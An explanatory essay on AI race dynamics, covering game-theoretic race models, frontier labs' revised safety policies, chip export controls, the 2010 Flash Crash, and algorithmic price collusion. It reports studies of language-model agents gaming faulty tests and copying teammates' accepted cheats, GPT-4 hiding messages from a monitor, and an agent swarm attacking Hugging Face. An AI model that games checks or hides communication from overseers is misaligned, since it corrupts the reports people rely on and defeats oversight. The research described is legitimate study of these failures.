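In race dynamics, each competitor gives up some safety for speed because it expects its rivals to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how careful people can end up in such a race.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are developing similar AI systems, and each can be careful or hasty. The table gives firm A's expected payoff, which combines its profits with its losses from accidents. Firm B faces the same payoffs.

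| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---:|---:|
| A is careful | 5 | −1 |
| A is hasty | 7 | 1 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 7 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and −1 by being careful. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both firms therefore hurry and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each by being careful. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis taught his students.

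A penalty of 3 on haste, such as a fine, lowers A's payoffs from haste to 4 and −2. Care is then better for A in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 2. Both firms ought to welcome this rule, because it raises their payoffs from 1 to 5 and neither ends up paying the fine.

If a lone hasty firm gets only 4, perhaps because it is likely to cause an accident that ruins it too, each firm now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. The firms no longer need a penalty to make them careful, but each needs good reason to believe that the other will be careful.

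Some AI executives have described their situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence, because an executive risks little by favouring a pause that nobody expects to happen.

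Even in the original game, firms that meet repeatedly may restrain each other. Suppose each firm is careful until it sees the other being hasty, and is hasty from then on. A firm that turns hasty first gains 2 in one round and loses 4 in every later round. It gains nothing overall if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, this threshold rises to 58%, so slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain.

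In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each competitor does better by rushing, whatever the others do. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether that condition holds.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

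A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each one weighs two effects of cutting its safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

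*s* = μ / (*en*)

or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity brings it down to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ lower than the leader's level, *s*. This is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the second team's expected payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/*e*, just low enough that the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

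The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2, meaning that capabilities can differ by up to twice what full safety costs:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

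Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every possible race, but a team that knows its rival is close behind can cut safety exactly when this helps it win. However, they point out that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

### When restraint can spread

In that model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

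Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race at full speed, and that *g* is one half. If they keep pace with the safety threshold instead, profits grow by 5% but there is no risk. In the simplest case, where the annual risk λ (lambda) is the same however far ahead of safety they are, both firms do better by pacing when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. So α − β is 10%, and the cutoff is 5% a year.

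Even above that cutoff, each firm might gain at the other's expense by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, and only pacing is at high risk. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

Information has the opposite effect here to its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The models' results differ because information about a rival helps firms show restraint only if they can act on it. Even then, it can weaken restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, quicker detection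 can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

The size of a potential catastrophe may not affect whether competitors race if their rivals would cause it anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race however large the shared disaster would be. In a simple case, a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a company that deploys its own version first would create the same 10% chance. The company's expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so its decision depends only on the benefit of being first.

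That reasoning fails if one country's restraint would make its rival more cautious. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may not be in even a selfish country's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Developers' incentives to take care also depend on who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but they alone bear the risk. This gives each developer a private reason to be careful that a shared disaster would not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from Armstrong and colleagues' model and proposes that developers agree in advance to share exceptional profits. In that model's terms, the agreement would reduce enmity because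 losing the race would be less bad for a developer.

These models show which facts matter, but their payoffs and risks are assumptions. What companies write about their rivals is more direct evidence.

### Two companies revise their promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It allows OpenAI to relax these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

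OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and make its own safeguards less effective. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal prevents less harm. This argument doesn't depend on profit and would apply equally if a university had published the rival model. But the provision gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. If every cautious company had the same provision, one reckless release would permit them all to lower their safeguards to just above the reckless company's level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after OpenAI published it.

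The provision shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals, but not that it gave in to that pressure. Competition would better explain relaxing safeguards that still prevented harm but drove customers away, while OpenAI's own account would better explain relaxing only those that a rival's model had made pointless.

Anthropic changed its policy more substantially in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections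 would set the pace".

Anthropic (2026) listed three difficulties in its announcement. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to implement. Press coverage mentioned competition more explicitly. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and according to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

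Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors can make such a case and it has not matched them. A loss of interest in the danger would therefore explain the policy poorly. The conditions are what we would expect from a company that thinks it is in a stag hunt. However, Anthropic had also changed its view of what a single company could achieve, and better security technology would have let one company achieve more even with the same rivals.

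Competition influenced Anthropic partly through what it expected to happen, since it wrote that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. The earlier promise was also less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

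Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably break. They note that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards and that it added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Their main worry about other companies is that they will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first one in 2023. If they were following Anthropic's example, they could also follow it in weakening their commitments.

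### Accusations and a delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and used its reputation for safety to court investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

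The signatories hold Anthropic responsible for its choices, whereas Anthropic explains those choices largely by its situation. Both could be right, since a company can face real pressure and still use it as an excuse. The statement contains no new evidence about motives, and the word "quietly" is hard to reconcile with a public announcement that listed the changes. But the share sale shows that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep developing as well as the reasons it gave.

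Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced a delay. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two measures are different, because a company can train a model without releasing it.

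Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay does not fit easily with the simplest version of the race argument, in which moving faster is always an advantage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not obviously punish it for slowing down. But six weeks is a short time, and delaying is easier for a company that is ahead than for one that is behind. The delay would be better evidence that restraint can spread if competitors also postponed their own training instead of using the time to catch up.

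In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support for the idea, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. So a company's beliefs about the danger can change its position even when its rivals remain the same.

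### Chips and the race between states

The United States and China are also competing in AI, and each government's measures affect the other's. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The policy could have two opposite effects:

US fear of Chinese AI → (+) export controls → (−) Chinese computing power → (+) US fear

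US fear of Chinese AI → (+) export controls → (+) Chinese investment in chipmaking → (+) Chinese chip production → (+) US fear

The first loop is balancing because the controls work and the fear subsides, while the second is reinforcing. The controls probably act faster through the first loop, because a company notices a missing shipment immediately but needs years to build a chip factory.

There is good evidence that export controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese manufacturers also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML has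 never been allowed to sell them these machines.

Evidence also supports the reinforcing loop. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than many observers had thought possible under the controls. In 2024, China set up a new state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the US chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has an interest in selling more chips to China, but if the loop is operating, we would expect Nvidia to lose customers to Chinese suppliers.

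It is harder to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. China had founded its first national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan already aimed for much greater self-sufficiency. Without the controls, China would still have built up its chip industry, though perhaps more slowly and with less help from private companies that preferred Nvidia's products.

Events in 2025 suggest that loosening US export controls on chips may not undo their effect. In April, the US government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. If Chinese buyers stay away even when US chips are available, China's drive for self-sufficiency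 no longer depends on the controls.

### Are races specific to industries?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried about a general AI race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that races to cut safety are common in the history of industry and that regulators know how to stop them. Their examples include steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation. Companies in these industries cut corners because other people bore the costs, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear them, as the penalty of 3 does in the first game.

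Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ from one industry to another, so they favour separate rules for each. Self-driving cars are one of their main cases. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its permit to operate in California after an accident, and later shut down its robotaxi business. Uber sold its self-driving unit. In this industry, haste was worse for both the companies and the public, partly because of regulators.

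The argument is strongest where people can see the harm and trace it to a product, and weaker for dangers that arise inside an AI company before it sells anything, or for general-purpose models that any industry can use. Regulation can take a long time. The US Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and Congress had to pass a much stronger law in 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to competition between states.

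### What could slow a race

Frontier developers depend on huge amounts of outside money, so a limit on financing could slow them all at once. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the gap between capability and safety widens because its two firms' top speed is higher than the speed of safety research. If a shortage of capital lowered their top speed to that of safety research, the gap would stop growing even if both firms kept racing. This works only if companies don't respond by cutting safety research first. Limiting only one company's financing would achieve much less, because investors could move their money to its rivals.

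States can't rely on a regulator above them, so they need agreements that members have reasons to keep. Of the two treaties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the more encouraging. Its members restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly. From 1990 a shared fund helped poorer countries pay to comply. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes, so giving up the old chemicals cost them less than they had feared. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

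During the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that each side could build against the other's missiles, because each would have answered the other's better defences with more missiles. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, since the radars and launch sites were large and took years to build. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

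Conditions for both kinds of agreement are less favourable in AI. AI developers have no safe substitute that does the same job, and satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what its owners are training there. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds the conditions for coordination less favourable for AI on most of them. This is one author's qualitative judgement, but compliance is hard to check. Inspectors inside AI companies would help more than satellites. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists outside evaluators with the same access as employees among the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay.

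On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a broad agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Disclosure and independent checks would make it easier to notice when a rival is rushing. If governments and companies are in a stag hunt, this might be enough, because each would hold back once it could see the others doing so. If they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would still gain by rushing unless an agreement also imposed penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did with its limits on trade.

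## Feedback between interacting AI systems

AI systems react directly to one another, often too quickly for anyone to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the harms that can result. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may conflict, and systems that ought to compete may cooperate at other people's expense. These failures can occur even when tests of each system alone reveal no fault.

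In a harmless case from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Either rule would have been reasonable against a human competitor. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, a loop gain above 1. At that rate, the price of a $100 book would pass $20 million in 52 rounds.

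Errors can also build up as systems copy one another. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of only about 6% per rewrite. An editor checking a single step might accept a loss that small.

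Shared faults are a danger even if the systems never communicate. Suppose 100 companies each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. An average of one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, all 100 agents will practically never fail on the same day. If the agents all run on the same model and fail for the same reason, all 100 will fail together on average one day in a hundred.

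### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, with no news to explain it. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account.

Prices were already swinging that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

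High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly passed them on. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling faster:

fund's sales → (+) trading volume → (+) fund's sales

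The strength of this loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. If every contract the program sells changes hands three times within a minute, including the original sale, the gain is 3 × 0.09, or 0.27, and the program sells 1.4 times as much as it would without the loop. At ten times, the gain is 0.9 and the program sells ten times as much. Above 11 times, sales grow until something stops them. These turnover figures are invented, but *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that trading volume per minute during the episode was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

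By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the contract reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes.

The fall had already spread to the stock market, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares. A later paper also titled *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) put the drop in the Dow Jones index at about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes,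 and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

### Did automated traders cause it?

In a survey that June, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the day's volatility mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". Kirilenko and colleagues partly disagree, concluding that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts remained on offer at the best price, the fast traders took them before anyone else could, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving. This makes little difference in calm markets but speeds up a fall. Their finding does not independently confirm the official report, which drew on an early version of their analysis.

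In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market and think it highly unlikely that he did. His orders were at prices far from the current one, and imbalances among such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They can't rule out, however, that some algorithms were monitoring distant orders. They find the earlier official explanation consistent with the data.

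They also found that reports of trades in a major share fund were arriving increasingly late as the crash began. Prices recovered just after the system started labelling the late reports as delayed. The delays may have been a symptom of heavy trading, or they may have given traders a good reason to withdraw. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned.

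If Waddell & Reed had sold more slowly, the 2010 flash crash would probably not have happened that afternoon. That counts against calling it structural under Google DeepMind's definition. But in Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available orders to slower traders who trade on a company's prospects, and no single fund controls that ratio.

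### Adding a balancing loop

US regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a sharp price move:

falling price → (+) trading pause → (+) time for buyers to arrive → (−) falling price

The stock market already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall and the market had dropped 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because a fall of that size did not trigger the breaker after 2:30 p.m.

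In June 2010 the SEC introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500 that moved 10% or more within five minutes. From 2013, price bands replaced these pauses. Trades can't occur outside a band around the recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent, citing evidence that they had reduced brief extreme swings and the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel. More than 90% of the time, a price that hit the edge of its band moved away within five seconds.

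The safeguard also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, some shares went through repeated pauses because trading restarted at inaccurate prices that set off the next pause. Exchanges must now hold an auction before trading resumes. The bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, and when they narrowed at 9:45 a.m., some shares hit the limit although nothing unusual had happened to their prices. The SEC approved narrower bands from the opening, even though past data suggested that this could quadruple the number of times shares hit the limit. The exchanges argued that traders would adapt. The SEC left that question open until it had data from the new bands, but judged the change a reasonable balance between preventing extreme swings and letting prices adjust.

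The market-wide circuit breaker now halts trading when the market falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that returns steadied afterwards and that traders had not rushed to sell before the halts. However, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes the evidence for a calming effect as inconclusive, though it reports no sign of harm.

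A trading pause helps most when the trading itself causes the fall, because a pause can't remove bad news. The market-wide circuit breaker first stopped trading in October 1997, and after the 30-minute halt prices fell again and triggered it a second time. The rapid recovery from the 2010 flash crash is consistent with a fall caused by trading, but Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the five-second pause caused the recovery.

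### High prices without an agreement

Pricing algorithms can settle into a stable pattern of high prices, which is bad for customers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn 5 a day during a two-day price war. Undercutting loses money if the rival responds after one day (25 over three days instead of 30), but makes money if the rival takes three days (55 over five days instead of 50). Fast reactions therefore make high prices easier to sustain, just as quick detection helps careful AI companies restrain each other.

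Pricing algorithms can learn by trial and error to keep prices high, without being told to cooperate. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), algorithms that adjusted their prices independently learned to keep them above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually raised their prices again. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices in simulated markets.

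The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins above the wholesale price rose by 9% at stations with competitors nearby, and by 28% in markets with two stations. The original study, by Assad and colleagues (2020), found the 28% increase only where both stations had adopted the software. Where just one had, margins did not change. We would expect this if the algorithms were responding to each other, but not if the software simply estimated demand better. A 28% increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to just over 10. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software.

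In a town with two stations, either owner could probably end the high prices by abandoning the software, so by the test of changing one actor, the harm is not structural. But neither owner has a reason to do so. Competition law may not help, because it usually depends on finding an agreement, and there may not be one. Hammond and colleagues mention some technical remedies, such as limiting sellers to a coarser set of prices, but researchers have tried these only in narrow economic settings.

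Reading the messages between AI agents may not reveal collusion either. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model in ordinary-looking text, and an equally capable monitor missed them 26% of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, the figure was 18%.

### Cheating that spreads

The software in these markets follows narrow rules or adjusts a price, whereas agents built on language models can read and imitate one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent was one session of a model, counted once per round if it ran for several rounds.

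The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

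When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 out of 68 team members with an empty record did.

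Vaid could therefore separate two explanations, that the label may act as permission or that the cheat may simply show agents a method that works. To test the first, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what was written about it in the record. Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. The method also matters, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

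Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' previous code. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and none of the code was labelled. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

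This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11% that cheated initially can't have copied it. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six such failures, while none cheated when the record was empty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so a single cheater does not always start an outbreak.

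Honest agents slowed the spread by posting warnings, which held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%. Warnings worked better before the record had accepted the cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

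### From experiments to real deployments

The experiments show that seeing a cheat can cause agents to cheat, at least in this setting. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly. About 80% of the agents also ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the task.

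A company that runs a team of agents could respond to cheating by changing the model, the tests or the labels, so cheating inside one company need not be a structural risk. Cheating would be harder to stop if agents from many companies built on the same shared code and no company controlled what the others accepted.

In March 2026, eight months before Vaid's paper, Merlin Stein of the UK's AI Security Institute judged in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that structural risks of AI agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data, analyse it or act on other systems. The judgement comes from the paper's discussion of earlier research, because a count of tools can't show whether the agents using them have caused harm. The Flash Crash does not contradict it, since the trading programs involved were not agents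 built on language models. Later in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so harm from agents acting together is no longer only theoretical, though a single company was running that swarm.

Stein's data suggest that the conditions for such harm are becoming more common. Tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or sending money, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so Vaid's programming tasks at least resemble the work agents mostly do. However, Stein counted only downloads and could not see whether agents used the tools or worked together.

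Stein's main concern for the future is many agents acting at once. If people let agents manage their savings, for instance, the agents might all withdraw money from the same bank within minutes. Each would be protecting its owner's money, as depositors protect their own in an ordinary bank run, but the bank would have much less time to respond. A stock exchange can pause trading because the orders pass through its computers. There is no single point at which to pause agents that act through thousands of separate tools, although a bank could still limit withdrawals from its own accounts.

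## Gradual loss of human influence and whether alignment would prevent it

People let AI agents manage their savings because it takes less time and may earn them more. Managers, editors and officials have similar reasons to hand over parts of their work. Suppose a purchasing manager has to approve each order that an AI system proposes. A competitor gets better prices by letting its system buy without waiting for approval, so the manager starts checking only the largest orders, and later only a monthly summary. Each step is sensible, and no one ever decides that the manager's judgement should stop mattering.

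Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could become permanent, and could even end in human extinction, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions depend on people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose much of their power to steer them.

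In the economy, people earn money by working, and their spending tells companies what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share at about 60%, roughly stable for over a century. If AI replaces most workers, less of the money goes to people by default, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Companies would have strong incentives to switch, because they can copy an AI system cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Expectations can speed up the change:

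expected automation → (−) training of workers → (−) use of AI → (+) expected automation

A reinforcing loop forms if students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, since employers then run short of people and turn to AI sooner.

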